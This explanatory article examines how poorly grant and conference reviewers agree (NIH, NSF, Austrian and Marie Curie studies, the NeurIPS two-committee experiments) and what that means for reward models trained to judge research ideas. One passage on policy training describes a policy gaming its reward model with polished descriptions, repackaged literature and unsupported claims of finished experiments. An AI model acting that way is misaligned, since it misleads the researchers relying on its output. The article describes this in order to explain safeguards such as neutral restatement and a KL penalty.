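# Low agreement among research reviewers and how reward models should treat it

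## How research is scored and how a reward model learns from the scores

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work. Funding agencies use it to choose among grant proposals, and journals and conferences use it to choose among papers. Reviewers usually give a score, and reviewers of the same work often give quite different scores. In 2026 several research groups trained AI systems on such judgments to pick out promising research ideas or propose new ones. Anyone training such a system has to decide whether to merge the scores for each idea into one number or keep them separate, and the choice affects which ideas the system favours.

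### From a reviewer's opinion to a number

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, assigns each proposal to at least three reviewers. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), each reviewer writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. Their panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of its proposals. After the discussion, every panel member gives a final score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants to NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases (NIAID), explains that members score privately in whole numbers, and gives an example in which an average of 1.34 is rounded to 1.3, for an overall impact score of 13.

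Reviewers also score separate criteria such as significance, innovation and approach, but no formula connects these to the overall score. NIAID tells applicants that reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, and that important work can get an exceptional score without being innovative. So two reviewers can agree on every strength and weakness of a proposal and still give it different overall scores.

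Most of what reviewers think is lost during the review process, and recently the loss has grown. In September 2026 NIH had over 35,000 applications waiting for a single round of decisions. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps two work-saving measures in place for that round. Panels discuss only 30–35% of applications, and some bullet points plus one sentence on the degree of consensus replace the written account of the discussion. A month earlier the agency had proposed to stop releasing the average score as well, and to report only whether a proposal was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One of the considerations behind the plan was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH would still use the average to determine the category.

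Conferences score finished papers in much the same way. At NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference, reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, the paper overall from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then makes the initial decision with a more senior chair. The conference tells reviewers that consensus is valuable but not mandatory, and that chairs only rarely overrule a unanimous panel. When reviewers disagree, the chairs have to decide whose assessment to accept. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines also include a separate category for highly novel ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate, and these papers must meet a higher bar for significance and originality.

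### Why developers want a model that judges ideas

Reviewers of a research proposal have to guess how the work would turn out and whether anyone would care, because a proposal, unlike most papers, doesn't come with results. Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are known, which research ideas are worth pursuing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more broadly, for judgment about what to read, which problems to take up and which methods to try.

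Researchers disagree about whether taste has a right answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and draws on the philosopher David Hume's view that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats taste as specific to each researcher. It scores each idea on six shared criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and defines a person's taste as the rule that turns the scores and the evidence behind them into a preference. Two researchers may agree on which idea is conceptually newer and which is more broadly applicable, yet prefer different ones. Someone who keeps preferring papers that the field goes on to ignore has poor taste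 by Tong and colleagues' definition, while by Fan and colleagues' definition the person's taste is unusual but not necessarily good or bad.

AI systems can already do a good deal of research. For parts of that work, developers can easily check the output by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, and they reward the model when it passes. Tong and colleagues point out that research ideas have no such check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) explain why this matters for AI safety research, much of which concerns the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. They argue that people may need to automate this research if automated AI development starts to outpace it, and that a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time and resources. Without an answer key, they use human judgment as the ground truth, but experienced researchers often disagree.

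Current language models still lag behind human researchers at proposing research. Zhong and colleagues gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in citing the same literature and 18% in stating the same ideas. Scoring proposals by how well they match later papers can penalise originality as well as bad judgment. But when experts rated proposals blind, they gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

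### Training on preferences, step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train a second model, called the policy. In this setting, the policy proposes or selects research ideas.

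The developer first collects judgments. Raters can score each idea or say which of two ideas they prefer. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 ideas each on a scale from −2 to 2. Tong and colleagues favour comparisons because, they argue, comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one in isolation. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better one idea is, so scores of 7 and 3 produce the same record as scores of 5 and 4. Some developers use citations instead of raters, including Tong and colleagues and Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*.

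Next the developer fits the reward model. This is typically a language model with its output changed to a single number, so that it takes in the text of an idea and returns a score, r. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, and the higher-scored item wins with probability 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. In the standard notation that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) follows, this means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons. A comparison adds only 0.13 to the sum if the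 model scored the winner 2 points above the loser, but 2.13 if it scored the winner 2 points below, so confident errors account for most of the correction.

The formula allows for inconsistency, since the lower-scored idea sometimes wins, but it does not include the rater's identity. If three out of five reviewers prefer A and two prefer B, the fit is the same as for a single reviewer who chooses five times and picks A three times. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, adds that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the options are complex, and mix several qualities that the reward model reduces to one number.

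The policy is trained last. Gu and colleagues first freeze the reward model so that its scoring no longer changes. The policy then writes eight ideas for each research request, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the ideas that scored better than their group more probable and the others less probable. Tong and colleagues instead run a round-robin tournament, in which their judge model compares every candidate with every other and a candidate's reward is the share of matches it wins. No reviewer sees the ideas at this stage, so the policy cannot recover anything the reward model failed to learn from the original judgments.

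An unrestrained policy would chase the score too hard. A reward model only approximates what its raters like, and Gu and colleagues name some ways in which a policy could exploit the difference: polished descriptions, repackaged literature, unsupported claims of finished experiments. Their own defence is to have another model restate each idea in neutral words before the reward model scores it, and to subtract points for specific weaknesses. The general safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the training step as maximising reward minus this penalty, or

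average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each idea the policy now writes, we take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is than under the starting model, then average these logarithms over the policy's ideas. If the policy stops writing half of its original ideas and writes each of the rest twice as often, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Multiplying the divergence by β gives the penalty subtracted from the reward, which here is 0.07 points at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 1. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it shifts toward the highest-scoring ideas. For any given β, an exact formula describes the policy that best balances reward against this penalty.

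### Contested ideas, heterodox judgments and mistakes

A contested idea is one on which competent reviewers are sharply divided. Calling an idea contested does not imply anything about which reviewers are right.

A heterodox judgment is a considered judgment that differs from the majority view in the field, and it may be right or wrong. It can concern an idea that is hardly contested, as when one person doubts a proposal that everybody else admires. A minority judgment on a small panel is not necessarily heterodox, since two reviewers who like a proposal and are outvoted by three sceptics may well agree with most of the field.

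A mistaken judgment rests on an error that the reviewer would correct if they noticed it, such as misreading a method or overlooking an earlier paper. The majority can also be mistaken, for example if three reviewers all miss the same paper. A heterodox judgment that later proves wrong was not mistaken in this sense, because the reviewer read the proposal properly and disagreed with the field.

Some disagreements between reviewers come from errors and others from considered differences of opinion. Baig and colleagues recorded pairs of AI safety researchers talking through their disagreements over proposals, and used a language model to sort the causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they had different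 views of the proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. The sample was only ten researchers from one field, so the exact shares don't mean much. But it took a conversation to find the causes, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the reviewer skipped a paragraph or has tried the method and watched it fail.

### Five reviewers and three ideas

Suppose that five reviewers score three ideas from 1 to 7, this time with 7 the best.

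| Idea | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Mean | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 reviewer |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 2 reviewers |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2 reviewers |

No reviewer dislikes idea A or is excited by it. Reviewers 1 and 2 rank B first, reviewers 4 and 5 rank D first, and only reviewer 3 would choose A. If all five are competent, B and D are contested ideas.

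Averaging the scores, as NIH does, makes A the winner, and so does comparing the ideas in pairs. Three of the five reviewers prefer A to B, and three prefer A to D. Between B and D, the panel splits two to two, with reviewer 3 indifferent. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these results put A about 0.41 above both B and D, because a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. With either set of scores as its reward, a policy gains by writing more ideas like A.

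There is a decent case for choosing A if the money covers only one project, because no reviewer would object to it. But four of the five reviewers would have picked something else, and a policy may make this choice thousands of times, while a panel makes it once. The table also doesn't show whether the two reviewers who gave B a 7 misread the proposal or saw something their colleagues missed. What should a reward model keep from these fifteen scores, and what should the policy maximise, so that a minority's 7 influences the result when it is well-founded but not when it is careless?

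## How agreement is measured and how little grant reviewers show

Researchers have measured disagreement among grant reviewers since the 1970s. They use several statistics, and the same panel's agreement can look high or low depending on which one is used. Most studies find that two reviewers' scores for the same proposal are only somewhat closer together than two reviewers' scores for different proposals.

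### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of proposals on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals and each recommends 20 for funding. They both recommend 8, both reject 68, and disagree about the other 24, so their percentage agreement is 76%.

This sounds respectable, but two people who each picked 20 proposals at random would on average agree about 68 of them (4 to fund and 64 to reject). Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

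kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. If each reviewer had recommended 50 proposals and they had still agreed about 76, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.52. So kappa depends on how selective the reviewers are and how often they agree. It can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree, if nearly every proposal gets the same verdict.

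Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, studied reviewers at Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder of health projects. These reviewers first decide whether a proposal is eligible and then score its quality from 1 to 10. Pairs of reviewers agreed about eligibility 83–93% of the time. Because most proposals were eligible, the researchers replaced the kappa they had planned to use with a coefficient that is less affected when most verdicts are the same. The same reviewers' quality scores were within one point of each other only about half the time.

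### The intraclass correlation

Scores need a different measure, because a 6 and a 7 are nearly the same opinion while a 2 and a 9 are not. The intraclass correlation (ICC) uses variance, which is roughly the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean:

ICC = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviews of the same proposal)

Take three proposals with two reviews each, on a scale from 1 to 9.

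| Proposal | One review | Another review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, which gives 2, 2 and 8 for the three proposals, or 4 on average. The proposals' average scores of 3, 5 and 7 also have a variance of 4, but part of it comes from disagreement between reviewers. Averaging two reviews halves the variance caused by disagreement, from 4 to 2, which leaves 2 for real differences between the proposals. The ICC is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33.

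An ICC is also the correlation between the scores two reviewers give the same proposal. An ICC of 1 means the scores are identical, and an ICC of 0 means one reviewer's score doesn't help predict the other's. It is easy to overestimate how much agreement the values in between represent. At an ICC of 0.3, the typical gap between two reviewers' scores is only about 16% smaller when they review the same proposal than when they review different ones.

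The five reviewers who scored ideas A, B and D in the previous section have an estimated ICC of zero, because the average scores of 5.0, 4.6 and 4.4 are closer together than we would expect from the reviewers' disagreement alone. Two of the reviewers strongly favoured B and two strongly favoured D, but the ICC treats these preferences as error, just as it would if all five had scored at random. A low ICC can therefore occur even when reviewers have firm, well-founded opinions that differ.

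### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how close reviewers' scores are to each other, and reliability is how well the scores distinguish the proposals. Reviewers who give everything a 7 or an 8 out of 10 agree closely, but their scores hardly distinguish one proposal from another. A reviewer who always scores two points below a colleague never agrees with that colleague, but the two rank the proposals in the same order.

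Scores are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, such as the promise of the research. Reviewers can agree on scores that aren't valid. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had scientists review proposals for the R01, NIH's main research grant. Investigator quality was the most reliable of NIH's criteria. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged it by counting publications and previous grants. Reviewers who count the same list will agree, whether or not the count has much to do with the project.

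Measuring validity requires an accepted measure of a proposal's true quality. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, point out that this is often unavailable, because success lies too far in the future or people can't agree on what counts as success. Studies of agreement are common partly because they don't need such a measure.

### What more reviewers would buy

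Funders usually average several reviews, which cancels out some of the differences between reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviews:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With two reviews and an ICC of 0.33, as in the table above, the average has a reliability of 0.5. With a single-review ICC of 0.18, three reviews give 0.40. To find out how many reviews would give 0.75, we solve the formula for k:

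k = 0.75 × (1 − 0.18) / (0.18 × (1 − 0.75)) = 13.7

So it takes about 14 reviewers to reach the target reliability of 0.75. That target comes from a rule of thumb by the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, who called reliability excellent at 0.75 or above, good from 0.6 to 0.75, fair from 0.4 to 0.6, and poor below 0.4.

The formula assumes that the extra reviewers resemble the existing ones and judge independently. If they do, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the pool's average opinion. It doesn't correct a mistake that the whole pool shares, and it reduces each dissenter's share of the average, from a third on a panel of three to a fourteenth on a panel of 14.

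Because averaging makes such a difference, an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes one review or the average of several. Even specialists confuse the two. Hesselberg and colleagues describe the best-known American figures, 0.18 to 0.37, as values for average ratings, but they are values for single reviews.

### Studies at funding agencies

Those figures come from 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) compared the NSF's own reviews with a second set from reviewers recruited for the National Academy of Sciences. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, quote the phrase that made the 1981 study famous, the "luck of the reviewer draw". AI conferences have since used the same design for papers.

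According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, Cicchetti's 1991 literature review gave ICCs for NSF proposals ranging from 0.18 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics. Averaging the roughly four reviews per proposal raised the ICCs to between 0.48 and 0.68. Cicchetti's figures and the experiment by Cole and his colleagues concern the same 150 proposals, so they aren't independent findings.

A much larger Austrian study found agreement in the same range. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund from 1999 to 2009. The data covered every field and included the rejected proposals. The ICC was 0.26 for a single review and 0.50 for the average of a proposal's reviews, with a mean of 2.8 reviews per proposal. The single-review ICC was lowest in the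 biosciences, at 0.18, and highest in the humanities, at 0.32. Part of this difference has a statistical explanation, which the next subsection covers.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real proposals in mock panels that imitated NIH's process. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was zero, with a confidence interval reaching 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on the research in it.

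Discussion greatly increased agreement within these panels, but the panels still didn't agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation of the project by Carnes and Pier (2017), reports Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterward. Between panels, it was −0.05 after discussion, slightly worse than chance. Panel members had persuaded each other, but different panels had settled on different scores. A developer who treated every panel member's final score as an independent judgment would greatly overestimate how reliable the labels are.

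### When all the proposals are good

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, dispute other researchers' claim that the zero in the mock panels is evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. They point out that NIH had funded all 25 proposals, which puts them in roughly the top 18% of applications. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. When proposals are similar in quality, their average scores differ little, so the ICC falls even if reviewers' scores for each proposal are as close as ever.

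The effect appears if the scores in the earlier table are changed to 3 and 5 for P, 4 and 6 for Q, and 4 and 8 for R. Each pair of reviewers is as far apart as before, but the averages are now 4, 5 and 6. The variance of these averages is 1, while the reviewers' disagreement alone should produce a variance of 2. That leaves no variance to attribute to differences between the proposals, so the estimated ICC drops from 0.33 to zero.

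Something similar happens in the Austrian data. Mutz and colleagues estimated the variance between proposals, on a 100-point scale, at about 81 in the humanities and 36 in the natural sciences. Subtracting these from the total variances leaves about 157 and 134 for disagreement between reviewers. The natural science reviewers thus disagreed slightly less than the humanities reviewers did, but their ICC was lower because the proposals they reviewed were more alike.

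Erosheva and colleagues then looked at the full range of applications. In a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications to NIH, the ICC of the scores before discussion was 0.34 for one review and 0.61 for an average of three. For 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) reviewed, the values were 0.37 and 0.64. By Cicchetti's rule of thumb, the reliability of one review is poor and that of an average of three is good. When they kept only the top 70% of applications or a smaller share, the estimate for one review fell to about zero in both sets.

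That last result somewhat overstates the problem. They selected the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which narrows the differences between applications' average scores but not the disagreement among reviewers. In the mock panels, new reviewers scored proposals that other people had selected. If scores followed a bell curve, selecting the top 18% by an average of three reviews would lower the ICC for new reviewers from 0.34 to about 0.2, and selecting them with perfect accuracy would lower it to about 0.1. Only the lower value is inside the interval that Pier and her colleagues found, so range restriction probably explains most of the drop to zero, but perhaps not all. With only about three reviews per proposal, the usual methods can also return exactly zero when the true value is slightly higher.

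The study by Forscher and colleagues suggests that the similarity of proposals explains only part of the low agreement. They had 412 scientists review 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH eventually funded all 48, but for half of them the reviewers saw an early version that NIH had turned down. With three reviewers, the overall score had a reliability of only 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reaching 0.5 took 12 reviewers for the overall score and 17 to 21 for a proposal's significance. The reviewers saw invented names in place of the applicants' own. Real NIH reviewers may agree more, partly because they all know which applicants are famous.

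The table lists the estimates. The last column gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a reliability of 0.75, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Study | Proposals | ICC, one review | Reliability of the average | Reviewers for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Cicchetti | 150, funded and rejected | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4 reviews) | 6–14 |
| Austria, Mutz and colleagues | 8,329, funded and rejected | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8 reviews) | 9 |
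| NIH, Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, funded and rejected | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviews) | 6 |
| AIBS, Erosheva and colleagues | 72, funded and rejected | 0.37 | 0.64 (3 reviews) | 6 |
| NIH re-review, Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 (3 reviews) | 36 |
| NIH mock panels, Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded | 0 | 0 | none would suffice |

Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, call studies that cover only accepted proposals statistically flawed, and these studies are flawed as evidence about peer review in general. But their low agreement figures are the relevant ones for a funder that has already rejected the weak proposals and must choose among the good ones. The same may be true for a policy in training. As it learns to avoid bad ideas, the ideas it still produces become more alike in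 quality, and a single reviewer's score becomes less useful for ranking them.

Even the higher agreement figures allow many wrong funding choices. Bartoš and Martinková calculated that with an ICC of 0.34, and with NIH funding 18% of applications on 2.8 reviews each, about 40% of the funded applications would not belong to the true top 18%. The calculation assumes that every proposal has one true quality, which reviewers estimate with error. If reviewers hold different standards for good reasons, the "true top" is only the set of proposals that would get the highest average scores from an unlimited number of reviewers.

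### Poor applications and fundable ones

Reviewers seem to agree far more about which applications are poor than about which deserve funding. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two independent reviewers on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. They called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, and 15% were. Both reviewers scored on the unfundable side of that line for 81–82% of the unfundable applications, but on the fundable side for only 33–35% of the fundable ones. The reviewers' expertise made almost no difference to these rates.

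Much of this gap comes from where the funding line falls. An application can easily reach a fundable average with scores of 1.2 and 2.6, even though the second score alone would be unfundable. If the two scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve with the mean and spread of the real ones, reviewers would still agree on 71% of the unfundable applications and 35% of the fundable ones. With the real scores' correlation of 0.23, they would agree on about 76% and 43%. The real gap is somewhat wider, so reviewers may be better at recognising weak work than strong work, but the difference is much smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

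The pattern reverses when disagreement is measured in points. The two reviewers were 0.57–0.66 points apart on fundable applications and 0.95–1.09 apart on the others. Gallo and colleagues note that the unfundable part of the scale is about three times as wide, so reviewers can differ more there and still agree that an application is unfundable.

Whatever their cause, these percentages matter to anyone who turns such scores into yes-or-no labels. About two thirds of the "fundable" applications had one reviewer who would not have funded them. Nearly a fifth of the unfundable ones had one reviewer whose score was good enough. That is roughly 110 applications, about as many as the whole fundable group. A yes-or-no label would not distinguish them from applications that both reviewers disliked.

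### High agreement in the Marie Curie programme

The European Union's Marie Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and mobility, looks like an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) analysed 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three experts scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a final score. The study reports an ICC of 0.67 and generally high agreement. The final score correlated at 0.96 with the average of the three separate scores, so the meetings changed little for most proposals.

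An ICC of 0.67 is about twice the NIH figure for one review, but the two numbers probably measure different things. The study doesn't state whether 0.67 is for one expert or for the average of three, but its other results suggest the average. Two experts' scores on the same criterion, such as scientific quality or impact, correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Combining the published correlations for all the criteria, with equal weights, gives a correlation of about 0.39 between two experts' total scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of three such scores has a reliability of 0.66, very close to the reported 0.67. If so, a single Marie Curie expert is only slightly more reliable than a single NIH reviewer.

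The study's main measure of agreement also understates how far apart the experts were. It is the average distance of the three scores from their mean, and for the typical proposal it was 5.4 points. Scores of 72, 80 and 88 give almost that value, although the highest and lowest are 16 points apart. The final scores clustered around 80 with a standard deviation of 11, so a 16-point difference could easily decide whether a proposal won a grant.

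The programme has one advantage over the mock NIH panels, because its data include weak proposals as well as strong ones. Pina and colleagues found that experts' scores differed by more points on low-scoring proposals, as Gallo and colleagues had found for unfundable applications. A shared view of the applicant probably doesn't explain the agreement, because the experts' scores for the researcher had some of the lowest correlations of any criterion.

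### How closely a model could match a reviewer

Low reliability limits how well a reward model can predict reviewers' scores. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had medium-sized language models score 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average score. The highest correlation was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between reviewers. They argue for judging such results against the reviewers' disagreement, which sets an upper bound on how well any outside system can do.

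The upper bound on a model's correlation with a single reviewer is higher than the correlation between two reviewers. If a model saw only the proposal and perfectly predicted reviewers' average opinion of it, its correlation with a single reviewer would be the square root of the ICC, which is 0.58 if the ICC is 0.34. Two reviewers correlate at only 0.34 because both of their scores contain personal deviations, while the model's prediction contains none. So a model can match reviewers better than they match each other by predicting the average opinion well, without having better judgment than any of them.

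To get beyond 0.58, the model would have to know whose score it is predicting, and that reviewer's deviations would have to follow a pattern. Forscher and colleagues found one such pattern, a general tendency to be harsh or lenient, but by far the largest part of the variance in their data came from neither the proposal nor the reviewer's general harshness. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) tested many possible causes on 134,991 Norwegian reviews and found mostly small effects. The remaining variance mixes considered opinions of particular proposals with mistakes and passing moods, and one score per reviewer and proposal is not enough to separate them.

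## Agreement among paper reviewers

Reviewers agree about finished papers no better than they do about grant proposals, even though a paper's results give them more evidence to judge. When an AI conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

### Journals

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for a single review was 0.34, the same as Erosheva and colleagues found for NIH applications. For studies that reported only kappa, the average was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of the manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5% of all the manuscripts.

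Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement. When Bornmann and colleagues weighted studies purely by precision, which gave large studies the most weight, the average fell to 0.23. They suspect publication bias, with small studies getting published only if they find high agreement. Study size alone explained nearly half of the variation between studies. Agreement was also higher in studies that didn't describe the reviewers' rating scale, an omission they take as a sign of poor quality. But only four of the 44 coefficients in the analysis came from studies with that omission, so the evidence that stronger studies find less agreement comes mainly from the effect of study size.

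Bornmann and colleagues want reviewers to agree more, but they also quote researchers who don't. One of them, Bailar, argued that very high agreement shows reviewers were "not properly selected for diversity". An editor who picks one specialist and one generalist should expect them to disagree more than two specialists would, and may make a better decision as a result.

### One conference, two committees

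In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two sets of reviewers assess the same papers. This directly measures how likely the decision on a paper is to change with different reviewers, which an ICC doesn't measure.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's programme chairs, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers. Before seeing the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%.

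| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%. This was close to what the chairs had expected, but it also meant that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun its review process, which alarmed the field.

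Both figures describe the same 43 papers. Each of them is on exactly one committee's list of accepted papers. The two lists have 43 and 44 entries, 87 in total, so the disputed papers make up 43/87 = 49% of the entries. In general,

turnover of accepted papers = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

which here is 0.259 / (2 × 0.262) = 0.49. The overall disagreement rate looks mild because it also counts the 101 papers that both committees rejected. A rejected paper had only a 17.5% chance of acceptance by the other committee.

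Two committees that each accepted 25% of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers, and the second would reject 75% of the papers the first accepted. The real committees had a kappa of 0.33, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Their turnover figure is imprecise because they accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the first committee's choices.

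The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Two committees, unaware of the experiment, reviewed the same 882 papers. They accepted 206 and 195 papers, with 99 in common, and disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1%. The turnover, or share of acceptances that the other committee rejected, was 203/401, or 50.6%.

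The drop from 25.9% to 23.0% is not a real improvement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%, which is the fairer comparison with 2014. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and many researchers believed that this growth had made decisions more arbitrary, but the experiments show neither that nor any improvement.

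Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Area chairs had marked decisions that could easily have gone the other way, and if these count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair conceded that the other committee was right.

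But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who saw only one set of reviews would have thought the paper was uncontroversial. Likewise, a developer with three or four reviews per idea can't assume that an idea is uncontested just because its few reviewers agreed.

### A more selective conference

Beygelzimer and colleagues argue that a conference would make its decisions more arbitrary by accepting only outstanding papers. They recalculated the 2021 results for stricter and looser standards, using the chairs' notes on which papers could move up or down and the chairs' choice of papers for talks.

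| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Turnover of accepted papers | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The two committees disagree less often as the conference becomes stricter, but only because both then reject nearly everything. The papers they accept overlap less and less. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

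That top row exaggerates the effect, since chairs also choose talks for their interest to a broad audience, and its percentage is based on only three papers. But the general pattern doesn't depend on that row. If the two committees' average scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.586, as the final scores did in 2021, the predicted turnover is 49% at the actual acceptance rate, very close to the real one, and about 74% at an acceptance rate of 3.1%. The reviewers are equally noisy in both cases, but few papers score far above the higher cutoff, so small differences in score decide most cases there.

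A policy trained to maximise a predicted score is in much the same position as a very selective conference.

### Subjective scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also reanalyzed the 2014 scores to find the source of the inconsistency. Their model divides each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper (variance 1.28), a part for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and a part for the reviewer's opinion of that particular paper (1.27). After correcting for harshness, they therefore attribute about 50% of the variation in scores to subjective opinion. They call the shared part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice the reviewers had in common.

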